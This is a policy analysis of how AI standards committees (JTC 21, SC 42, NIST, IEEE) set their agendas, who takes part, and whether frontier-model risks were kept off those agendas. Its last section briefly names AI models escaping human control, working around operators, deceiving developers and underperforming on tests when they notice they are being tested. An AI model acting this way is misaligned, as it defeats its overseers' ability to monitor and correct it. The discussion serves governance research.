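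The order to pause reports is harder to classify. Officials made the decision privately, and outsiders learned of it from a leak. Without the leak, readers would have seen only that the reports had stopped, which the centre's small staff and lack of a permanent director could easily have explained. Once Budd and Khanna objected, the order became the subject of an open dispute of the kind Dahl studied.

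A public decision can also lead to nondecisions that nobody sees. A NIST scientist who has read the Action Plan may never suggest a project on misinformation, and a university that wants to work with NIST may leave the word out of its proposal. These would be further cases of anticipated reactions. To look for them, a researcher could start with the feedback that NIST published while writing the framework, which records what organisations asked for before 2023. The researcher could then ask those that wanted misinformation or environmental harm covered whether they have raised the subject with NIST since, and if not, why.

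## Who takes part, and does it affect what is proposed?

NIST published online the comments it received on its risk management framework, so anyone can see which organisations asked for what. JTC 21 keeps its membership list confidential, and two attempts to find out who its experts work for have reached opposite conclusions.

### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, published *Bias baked in*. It identified 143 people involved in JTC 21, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and the remaining 29 fell outside these groups.

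The researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom others described as members in posts, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. They couldn't confirm every membership, and they knew the list was incomplete because the Commission had told them the committee had more than 200 registered experts. They saw no reason to think some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. This is doubtful, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does. Consultants were therefore probably overrepresented on the list.

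Two months later, the committee's own inclusiveness group, chaired by ETUC, surveyed members and experts from 14 to 31 March. The group asked about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented, and planned to compare the answers with attendance at plenary meetings (ETUC, 2025). In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wrote that, according to the results, "civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

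The Commission did not give the percentages, the number of people who answered or the response rate. The group circulated the results inside the committee in August 2025, and ETUC promised a public synthesis in its next newsletter, but the November edition did not contain one. In December ETUC listed the survey's topics without any figures. The full results are on an online platform that requires a login.

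The European Commission had previously taken the opposite position, acknowledging in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, that industry still supplied the majority of participants. But it had no statistics at the time, and it later told the Ombudsman that the membership list does not show experts' employers. Its January statement was therefore an impression and can't settle which count is right.

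### How both counts could be accurate

The treatment of consultants alone could explain the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 65 of 143 people, or 45 per cent, were outside companies and consultancies. If only seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the non-industry group would have reached 72, a majority, matching the Commission's result. If all 24 had done so, the non-industry share would have been 62 per cent. A self-employed consultant might honestly choose the label "independent". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

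Small companies are another source of confusion. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) lists small and medium-sized enterprises separately from industry when it describes the balance the committee should aim for. The founder of a ten-person AI company might therefore count as industry in one survey but not in another.

Different response rates between groups could also reverse the result, and civil society groups had an obvious reason to answer a survey about inclusiveness. Suppose that 110 of 200 experts work for companies or consultancies. If 40 per cent of them answer the survey and 60 per cent of the other 90 do, the organisers receive 44 answers from industry and 54 from everyone else. Industry then makes up 55 per cent of the members but only 45 per cent of the respondents.

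Even if the 55 per cent figure is right, the company representatives were not a bloc. More than half worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. DEKRA, which had two, sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in requirements that an auditor can check. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, the four largest US contingents, together had at least 11 current employees on the committee, about 8 per cent of the people identified. Corporate Europe Observatory's more serious charge is that such companies can place people in several national delegations at once.

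### Who sits on the national committees

Most proposals have to get through a national mirror committee, so the membership of these committees matters more here than JTC 21's total. Some of them publish their members, so Corporate Europe Observatory could count from lists instead of LinkedIn profiles:

- In France, industry made up more than half of AFNOR's AI committee, researchers 18 per cent and civil society 4 per cent.
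- In the United Kingdom, over half of the members came from industry, and two of the 89 came from civil society.
- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions. This looked like consensus, but it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend the same company's comment.

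SC 42 requires at least five countries to supply experts for a new project. The requirement applies to countries, not employers, so a multinational with staff on five mirror committees could in principle provide all five experts, if those committees voted for the project. A charity with one office would have to find allies in four other countries.

However, fewer people do the work than appear on the list of members. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. A persistent drafter from a university or a charity can therefore have far more influence than a 4 per cent share suggests, but getting in is often difficult. In the European Commission's *WORKSTREAM 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered had no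 contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standardisation.

### The people who run the work

Some positions give their holders much more influence over an agenda than ordinary membership does. The table combines Corporate Europe Observatory's findings from late 2024 with the Commission's account to the Ombudsman.

| Position | What the holder does | Who held it |
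|---|---|---|
| Chair of SC 42 | Judges consensus and decides when a draft moves on | A vice president of Huawei's research arm |
| Convenors in SC 42 | Run working groups and judge their consensus | Included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant with 17 years at Microsoft |
| Editors of ISO/IEC texts on JTC 21's programme | Write and revise the drafts | Company employees for six of the seven texts with a named editor |
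| Heads of delegation in JTC 21 | Present their country's position | Microsoft employees for at least three countries |
| Convenor of JTC 21's Working Group 2 | Runs the group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | Small Business Standards |
| Leader of JTC 21's inclusiveness group | Organises the newsletter, surveys and workshops | ETUC, with a co-chair from the consumer body ANEC since 2025 |

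Working Group 2, whose convenor does not come from a large technology company, is the most important counterexample to the view that such companies run the committee. It also postponed the risk catalogue, which began as an annex to the risk management standard. The group made the catalogue a separate document in 2025, after receiving more than 1,300 comments on the standard's draft. That workload is enough to explain the decision. Small firms may have their own reasons to prefer a shorter standard, but there is no sign that Small Business Standards imposed one.

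The inclusiveness group began in January 2023 as a joint initiative of ETUC and Small Business Standards. It doesn't write standards, but it can put people in touch with those who do. In April 2025 it helped run a workshop where the editors of the risk management standard presented its structure to invited civil society groups and heard their views. The participants were therefore reacting to a choice of subjects that others had already made.

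Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and as Shrishak put it, "those who already have a policy can set the frame." The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. This can happen without bad faith, because a group with nothing written will welcome any competent text.

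A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make ISO/IEC 42001 Europe's quality management standard under the AI Act. The companies lost because the Commission ruled the text unsuitable, but the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by over a year. JTC 21's members later backed adopting the text as an ordinary European standard, by 21 votes to none with five abstentions. The editor's position helped to get the text onto the agenda but did not determine its legal effect.

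The rules require heads of delegation to present the position their mirror committee has agreed, so their influence is in how they present it. "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," one JTC 21 expert remarked. Such an abstention would look the same in the minutes as any other.

Project leaders may matter more than any of these for new subjects. At ISO and IEC, the proposer nominates the project leader. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the Commission reports who employs the project leaders.

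### What it costs to take part

National standards bodies often charge a membership fee. The ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reported that the leaders of Belgian environmental, social and consumer organisations had written to their economy minister asking that the Belgian standards body remove this barrier. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents alone had taken nine months.

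EU law requires the European standards bodies to let four kinds of interest take part: small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The Commission funds one organisation for each, as its reply to the Ombudsman sets out:

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
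| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they cover all of the organisations' work on standards. ETUC's experts, for example, also follow machinery, workplace safety and human resource management. A Commission evaluation concluded in June 2025 that EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory considers the funding often insufficient. Both can be true, because a grant can cover what an organisation spends and still leave it unable to afford a second expert. According to the Commission, ECOS seems to follow the AI work without taking an active part in technical discussions, so environmental subjects have fewer regular advocates in those discussions than consumer subjects do.

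Foundations and other public programmes add to this. ETUC reported that a grant from the European AI & Society Fund had allowed ANEC to set up an AI task force with nine members from eight countries. ANEC trains them to join their national mirror committees, which is a sensible use of the money because the four funded organisations have no vote in JTC 21. When JTC 21 put its proposed trustworthiness framework to a ballot in early 2024, ETUC urged civil society organisations to become active at national level. SaferAI, a non-profit, attended the Copenhagen meeting as part of a national delegation.

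Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to go further and apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude the companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a reasonable objection to a ban, but it doesn't answer the group's more modest request that consultants name their clients. The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation, and suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

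### SC 42 and the IEEE

Less is known about who attends SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory had to use a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. The study predates SC 42 by 13 years. People who work in both committees told the group that JTC 21 is more diverse and that participants at the international level come almost exclusively from big technology companies, but this is their impression rather than a count.

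The chair of SC 42 works for Huawei, a Chinese company, while the American standards body runs the secretariat. China and the United States have one vote each. Counting votes by country would therefore miss much of a large company's influence, but counting leaders by employer would exaggerate a country's influence. In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory found four Huawei employees in JTC 21 and no representatives of any other Chinese company.

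Equal votes give poorer countries less influence than they appear to, because a new project also needs members that can pay for experts. Travel adds to the cost. SC 42 held its plenary meetings near Versailles in October 2024, in Delhi in April 2025 and in Sydney in October 2025. At the Delhi meeting, SC 42 considered a Canadian paper on making it easier to take part, which led to a survey of how national bodies recruit and keep their experts.

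European societal groups face the same expense. ETUC can propose projects at SC 42 in its own name, but that right is of limited use if it can't attend meetings to defend its proposals. No contributor to the inclusiveness newsletter managed to attend the Sydney meeting, so ETUC had to report on it from the documents. Dornier told Corporate Europe Observatory that an organisation would have to double its resources to follow the international work as well as the European.

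Standards bodies also look for new subjects mainly by asking existing participants. SC 42's parent committee planned a summer 2026 survey of national bodies and its own groups about future standards (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). A charity with no seat on a mirror committee would have had to persuade someone else to mention its subject. ISO's open consultations are an exception.

The IEEE is easier to study in one respect, because its published standards list the members of the working group and the balloting group. A researcher could look up their employers and countries. But the lists cover only finished projects, so they would not show who worked on the abandoned project on nudging. They also would not show who stopped attending.

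### From participation to proposals

Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission both count participants, but neither links them to the projects they proposed or opposed. Büthe and Mattli's survey was about firms' influence over the text of standards in other industries.

The best clue comes from the dispute over the definition of risk. ISO's definition allowed a company to weigh harm to people against its own opportunities. An expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at SC 42 had challenged it until it came up in JTC 21. JTC 21, which raised the objection, had more civil society members and public officials than the more industrial SC 42, but it was also writing standards for a law that protects fundamental rights, which made the problem much harder to miss. The case depends on one anonymous source, and it doesn't show how much of the difference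 was due to the members and how much to the law.

The agenda also affects who takes part. Rights organisations joined JTC 21 because the AI Act concerns fundamental rights, and the Commission says that far more of them take part there than in other work on product safety. If a committee has many such members and many projects on rights, the members may have joined because of the projects.

A study could separate the two by comparing proposals before and after an outside change in who can attend, such as ANEC's grant. It would have to record the ideas turned down by mirror committees as well as those that reached a ballot, who suggested each one, and what the sponsors wanted the document to do. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, observed that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. If so, industry's influence may be easier to see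 in how many subjects end as guidance than in the list of subjects.

Such a study would also need to allow for decisions that affect every participant. On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering any new proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request. A working group can start on other subjects only after it has dealt with the enquiry comments on its requested standards. The board acknowledged that some of the waiting proposals met a market need, so the pause held up companies as well as charities. The board wanted to finish late standards, but the pause is a nondecision while it lasts, because it keeps proposals from reaching a vote whatever their merits. It still affects participants unequally, because a large company can pursue its subject at SC 42 or the IEEE, where it already has staff, while a consumer group that has spent its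 grant on JTC 21 will probably have to wait.

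## How can one show that a subject was kept off?

JTC 21's pause on new proposals is easy to show because the technical board of CEN and CENELEC announced it to the committee. But most claims that a committee kept a subject off its agenda are about something that did not happen, and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone can prove them.

### The objections and the replies

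Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, raised the basic difficulty in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963). At any moment a city is failing to do countless things, and a researcher can study only a few of them. Polsby feared that the researcher's own politics would determine which ones. He argued that if people in the city were openly pursuing a goal, Dahl's method had "a reasonable chance of capturing" it (quoted in Debnam, *Nondecisions and Power*, 1975). The same difficulty arises with AI standards, since anyone can list many risks that a given standard omits.

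Wolfinger doubted that anyone could gather the data, and he argued that the concept of nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about politics. He also thought that even the available data would not support sensible conclusions about who has power. He was unimpressed by the Baltimore fieldwork that Bachrach and Baratz reported in 1970. They had counted both conservative appointments to the city's boards and liberal majorities on its task forces as nondecisions. They also counted a business association's support for racial integration, because it deepened the split between middle-class and militant Black residents. If appointments of either kind confirm the theory, it is hard to imagine one that would count against it.

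Silence can also have innocent causes. Wolfinger cited the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that staying out of a campaign can be rational because one person's effort rarely changes the result. Powerful people keep quiet too. In a study of Seattle, most of the businessmen regarded as the city's most influential favoured a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to support it publicly, and it was defeated.

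Debnam complained that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control with the mobilisation of bias. Covert control means that somebody intends to stop an issue, whereas the mobilisation of bias may work against anyone, including the people in charge. He also thought that a researcher looking for nondecisions must know exactly where the boundary of politics lies, because nondecisions occur at that boundary. But he accepted that one may reasonably ask why a community did not do something, and that the answer concerns power if the inaction was intentional.

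In 1962 Bachrach and Baratz proposed that researchers start with an institution's values, rules and procedures, then ask who gains and who loses from them, then examine how the gainers keep awkward issues from coming up, and only then turn to the recorded decisions. They later added the requirement that someone have a grievance, overt or covert. This is a good answer to Polsby, because it reduces the endless list of missing subjects to those that somebody wanted raised. They had less to offer on how to gather data. In 1970 they conceded that questioning the people involved would achieve little, since some would be unaware of what had happened, some would want to hide it, and others would be preoccupied with having lost.

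### Dirty air in two steel cities

Matthew Crenson tried to supply the missing evidence in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He began by asking why two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both badly polluted, acted thirteen years apart. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, while Gary did nothing comparable until 1962.

Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which had founded the city in 1906. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted on pollution. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought pollution control in Gary. Its executives would agree with campaigners that the air was terrible and then take no position, so the campaigners had no opponent to argue with. He inferred that the company's reputation for power had been enough to keep the issue off the agenda. When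 Gary's officials finally wrote an ordinance, they anticipated what the company would accept.

Crenson then used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities to test whether the pattern was general. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, even after he accounted for how dirty the air was.

East Chicago's ordinance partly answers Polsby, because it shows that pollution control was a realistic subject for a steel city at the time and not simply a policy Crenson liked. Crenson's explanation for the difference between the two cities is less secure. Critics, including Polsby, suggested that people in Gary may have accepted dirty air to keep their jobs. Gary also differed from East Chicago in more than one way, with a dominant employer, a stronger party and more than twice as many people. Debnam praised Crenson's ingenuity but objected that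 the wider study reduced the 51 cities to "little more than statistical artifacts".

Wolfinger used a comparison of this kind to dispute Bachrach and Baratz's suggestion that New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, might have proposed only the redevelopment that the prominent citizens on his advisory commission would accept. He pointed out that in 1966, on a measure based on federal grants, New Haven's redevelopment programme amounted to $790.25 per resident, compared with an average of $53.51 for all cities. If Lee was holding back, it did not keep the programme small. But the figures can't show whether he avoided particular kinds of redevelopment.

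### A four-part test

These arguments suggest four things to look for before concluding that a subject was kept off:

1. **Demand.** An identifiable person or organisation asked for the subject, or demonstrably wanted it.
2. **Gate.** The subject had to pass a point at which it could stop before a formal decision.
3. **Obstacle.** An identifiable actor or rule stopped it there.
4. **Comparison.** A similar case without that obstacle went differently.

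Identifying the demand answers Polsby's objection, and identifying the gate answers Debnam's point about boundaries. Gates are easier to identify in standards bodies than in cities, because standards bodies' procedures specify when a proposal goes to a ballot. It is important to record whether the obstacle was a person or a rule, since a rule can stop a subject that nobody wanted to suppress. The comparison helps avoid blaming an obstacle for something that would have happened anyway.

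JTC 21's pause meets all four criteria. The waiting proposals show that there was demand, registration was the step they had to pass, and the board's decision stopped them there. For comparison, the committee could earlier start projects outside the Commission's request, such as the standard on AI ethicists.

Crenson's account of Gary meets the test less well. There were campaigners and a city council that could have acted, and East Chicago provides the comparison, but the obstacle was only a reputation. The test will therefore miss some real cases, especially when people kept quiet because they expected to lose. A researcher could still establish the demand from an unsent proposal or a private email, and the obstacle from interviews about why the author gave up. Without such evidence, it is safer to leave the question open than to treat silence as proof.

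### Five findings

A subject can be missing from a standard for several reasons, and each requires different evidence. The table lists five findings and shows when each would also involve a nondecision.

| Finding | When it applies | When it is also a nondecision |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Someone with the authority to say no did so | The refusal came before the formal decision, for example when a chair ruled a proposal out of scope |
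| Postponed | The body put the subject off but left a way back | A rule or leader keeps a live proposal from a vote, or the promised return never comes |
| Outside the mandate | The body's scope, or the law or request it works under, excludes the subject | Someone narrowed the mandate to keep out a known demand |
| Handled by another body | Another body has a real project on the subject | The transfer ended the demand without a decision, and the other body did not do the work |
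| No known proposal | A reasonable search finds nobody who asked for it | Cannot be established on this evidence |

More than one finding may apply to a subject, particularly if it came up several times. A proposal that loses a ballot counts only as "refused". A finding of "outside the mandate" needs a source for the exclusion. For example, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so JTC 21 could not write a harmonised standard for them under the Act.

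"No known proposal" is the weakest finding, because it depends on how much the researcher could see. It is not evidence that nobody cared about the subject or that somebody suppressed it.

### ISO and safety at work

ISO's long refusal to standardise the management of occupational health and safety illustrates the test with a case whose outcome is known. By 1996 ISO had published ISO 14001, its environmental management standard, and some national bodies wanted an equivalent for safety at work. ISO held an international workshop in Geneva that September to discuss the proposal. Many participants opposed such a standard, and in early 1997 ISO's Technical Management Board decided not to develop one.

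The British standards body, BSI, then formally proposed a new committee, but the proposal failed in 2000 because it received less than the required two-thirds of the votes. The subject came up again in 2007, when the governing body of the International Labour Organization (ILO) asked ISO not to write such a standard, and ISO again did not proceed. ISO's members approved a project in 2013, and ISO published ISO 45001 in March 2018.

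Opponents had serious reasons. Governments already regulated safety at work, and employers feared the cost of another certificate. Many also thought the ILO was better suited to handle the subject because governments, employers and workers all have a say in its decisions. Trade unions had no such guaranteed place at ISO. On this view, keeping the subject off ISO's agenda protected workers' influence over it, although nondecisions are usually criticized for taking influence away from such groups.

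BSI made a formal proposal, so the demand is beyond doubt. In 1997 the board stopped the subject before the members could vote on a project. This comes close to a nondecision, although the board acted openly and heard both sides first. In 2000 the members did vote, so the right finding for that year is "refused", and the period as a whole is not a single case of suppression.

One comparison is environmental management, which ISO had taken up without facing a body like the ILO. The match is imperfect because the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio had given environmental standards a strong political push. A better comparison is OHSAS 18001, a specification for managing safety at work that BSI and a group of other standards and certification bodies published outside ISO in 1999. It showed that the subject was mature enough to standardise and that companies would use the result, so technical difficulty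 does not explain ISO's refusal in 2000.

Recording the subject as "handled by another body" would also have been premature in 1996. The ILO did not publish its own guidelines on safety management until 2001, and they did not call for certification, which many supporters of an ISO standard wanted. A claim that another body is dealing with an AI risk needs the same check. That body should have a project on the risk, and the project should offer something like what the proposers asked for.

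The change in 2013 is harder to explain. ISO and the ILO signed a cooperation agreement that August, but ISO's members had already approved the project. By then tens of thousands of organisations held OHSAS 18001 certificates, so demand had grown, but the ILO's objections had not disappeared. Opponents remained strong enough after the project opened to defeat the first enquiry draft in 2016, when more than a quarter of the votes were negative.

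### What AI committees keep confidential

A researcher could reconstruct the dispute over workplace safety because the ILO and ISO argued in public over two decades. AI committees are newer, and their disputes mostly take place in working groups. Nobody seems to have published a study applying the concept of the nondecision to AI standards.

The rules of CEN and CENELEC make such a study difficult. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that under their internal regulations working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Under the code of conduct, experts who use information they have heard must not reveal who supplied it or whom that person works for without consent, unless the official minutes include the information. An expert could therefore tell a researcher that a working group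 had dropped a subject but not who had argued against it.

These rules affect every part of the test. Contributions to a working group would show the demand, agendas would show whether it came up for discussion, and minutes might show what blocked it. A list of affiliations would show whether the objectors shared a commercial interest. Even the Commission officials with access to JTC 21's online platform can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. SC 42's plenary decisions are easier to study because its resolutions are public.

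Some of this secrecy has defensible reasons. Experts may speak more freely and change their minds more easily if nobody quotes them. CEN and CENELEC also earn money from selling standards, which would be harder if the drafts were free. These reasons are much weaker for keeping an agenda or a list of employers secret, because nobody could use either in place of the standard.

Researchers can still obtain some evidence. The copyright policy lets contributors go on using their own material as long as this does not harm the use of the common work. An organisation that asked for a neglected risk to be covered can therefore probably publish its original proposal, which would show that the demand was made. CEN and CENELEC also have to report to the Commission every six months on their work under the AI request, including how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. A researcher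 could ask the Commission for these reports.

CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform the public about AI than about other standards. They pointed to JTC 21's website, its LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Without the newsletter, outsiders might never have heard of the risk catalogue. But its editors choose what to report, so a subject's absence from the newsletter is also weak evidence that it was kept off the agenda.

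### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The most sustained attempt to open JTC 21's records began with Corporate Europe Observatory's research into the committee's membership. The group sent the Commission questions in December 2024 and met its officials in January 2025. On 12 May it sent the Commission a paper in which an external lawyer argued that standard-setting must respect the EU's rule-of-law principles. The same day it asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which set aside the risk catalogue.

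The Commission replied on 28 August that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review that answer but did not. It had already taken its case to the Ombudsman on 16 July.

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction* concerned the legal status of harmonised standards, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group argued that the drafting process should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and secure a better balance of interests.

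The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that JTC 21 would have to make broad discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, which she found difficult to reconcile with recent case law. She asked thirteen questions and requested documents for inspection, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

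The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also acknowledged its power to review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. It accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail, but maintained that CEN and CENELEC were private organisations responsible for their own structure and procedures.

The Commission concluded that it must refuse access to the documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It reasoned that neither a draft standard nor the minutes and contributions behind it are part of EU law until the Commission cites the standard, so the 2024 judgment creates no overriding public interest in disclosing them.

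The argument is coherent but fits agenda control poorly, because a committee chooses its subjects years before a standard is cited, and access to the finished standard does not reveal what was left out. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho wrote that important issues remained after the judgment. She noted that the court had not ruled on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked the Commission for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal means it had to demand more openness.

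Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the resulting standards was meaningful. But Anjinho stressed that transparency is important for measures that play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions only the request for more transparency in its headline.

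The decision cleared the Commission of failing in its own duties. It also supported Corporate Europe Observatory's main concern, but did not order anything to be published. Because the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct and not how JTC 21 chose its subjects, the result does not prove that the committee kept nothing off its agenda.

The Ombudsman cannot force an institution to follow her suggestions, but EU institutions followed them in 78 per cent of cases, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). The rate may be lower here, because the Commission would have to persuade two private organisations to change their practices.

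The current standardisation regulation, 1025/2012, requires the standards bodies to publish their work programmes and to give the Commission any draft it asks for. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a replacement. The European Parliament and Council could use the new regulation to go further and require the publication of agendas, rejected proposals and experts' employers, at least for standards that the Commission has requested.

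## Were the risks of the most capable AI models kept off?

Standards bodies rarely publish the proposals they turn down, so a search for missing subjects has to start with the projects they accepted. Five risks are worth looking for, because AI companies and governments already associate them with the most capable models:

- people losing control of a model
- a model deceiving its developers or users
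- a model helping someone to make biological or chemical weapons
- a model carrying out cyberattacks, or helping someone else to
- thieves copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which would let them run it without its safeguards

None of these subjects appears in a title on the July 2026 data sheet from Portail Qualité, which lists the main projects at SC 42 and JTC 21. But the sheet has only 13 entries for SC 42's 48 unfinished projects, and a project with a general title can cover a specific risk. The projects closest to each subject are more informative.

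### What the nearest projects cover

Human oversight is the standards topic closest to loss of control. SC 42 is drafting ISO/IEC 42105, which ETUC describes as guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems. JTC 21's prEN 18229-3 will set requirements for the oversight of high-risk systems, and the IEEE has published a standard on fail-safe design, IEEE 7009. A stop button and a trained operator help when a system malfunctions, but much less if a model works around the operator, which is the case that worries safety researchers. SC 42's computational group plans a topic on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is closer to this problem but at least five years away.

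No project obviously covers deception by AI models. SC 42's standard on AI-enhanced nudging tells organisations how to design nudges responsibly, which concerns influence that a company builds into a product on purpose. A model that does badly in a test because it has noticed that it is being tested is a different problem, and it may mislead its own developer.

Two SC 42 drafts might be relevant to weapons. One offers guidance on the risks of generative AI. The other describes red-teaming, which testers could use to find out how much information a model can give about making a nerve agent. However, a testing method does not specify which dangers a company should test for or what result should stop a release. NIST has gone further. Its Generative AI Profile lists easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons among the risks, and its testing centre, CAISI, checks advanced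 models for related abilities. But the profile is voluntary, and the tests depend on agreements that companies can refuse.

JTC 21's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is about protecting an AI system from attackers. A model that could break into a hospital's network might still pass an audit under that standard. NIST's profile does cover the risk that AI makes cyberattacks easier, and CAISI tests for it, although the NSA now has the main authority.

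Of the five, the security of weights is the closest to becoming a requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to protect high-risk systems against confidentiality attacks, among others, so prEN 18282 will probably have to cover weight theft to some extent. But a company's most capable model may not be part of any high-risk system, especially before its release. Judging by their titles, the published standards in the IEEE's 7000 series do not cover weights, deception, weapons or cyberattacks either, though the IEEE publishes many standards outside that series.

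### A code of practice instead of a standard

The AI Act addresses these risks in separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Companies that provide the most capable ones must test them, assess and reduce their "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

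The Commission's June 2025 request to the standards bodies left these models out, so JTC 21 has no mandate to write harmonised standards for them. Companies have had to look for the details in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs to lead the drafting. The chairs wrote each draft and decided which comments from companies and other participants to accept. They therefore had more control over the text than a convenor in JTC 21 has. They had less control than Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter, because a company that disliked the final text could refuse to sign it and show in some other way that it complied with the law.

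The list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank between the first and third drafts. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) found six risks in the first draft. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had five, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had four. The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) kept the same four.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
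|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Renamed "loss of human oversight" | Old name restored | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
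| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, if illegal | Moved to an optional list | An example to consider |

The drafters explained most of these changes but seldom named the people who had asked for them. In the second draft they made automated AI research part of another risk, explaining in the notes that a capability is not a risk in itself. In the third they went back to the original name, "loss of control", because participants had found it clearer.

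The removal of discrimination as a listed risk caused the biggest dispute. The second draft included practical tests for choosing risks, such as whether major international frameworks recognised the risk and whether the company behind a model could assess it. The third draft dropped those tests and concentrated on risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Its drafters accepted that some of the omitted risks were serious, but thought other laws or other parts of the AI Act dealt with them better.

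In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this a narrow reading of an Act that explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination. It also argued that discrimination can meet the drafters' criterion, citing a study in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who used it. This is a strong reply because it accepts the drafters' own test.

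The consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the list of risks, which was one of the two main complaints in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that the draft had moved further from protecting fundamental rights. CAIDP belonged to three of the Code's working groups but could not get the changes it wanted.

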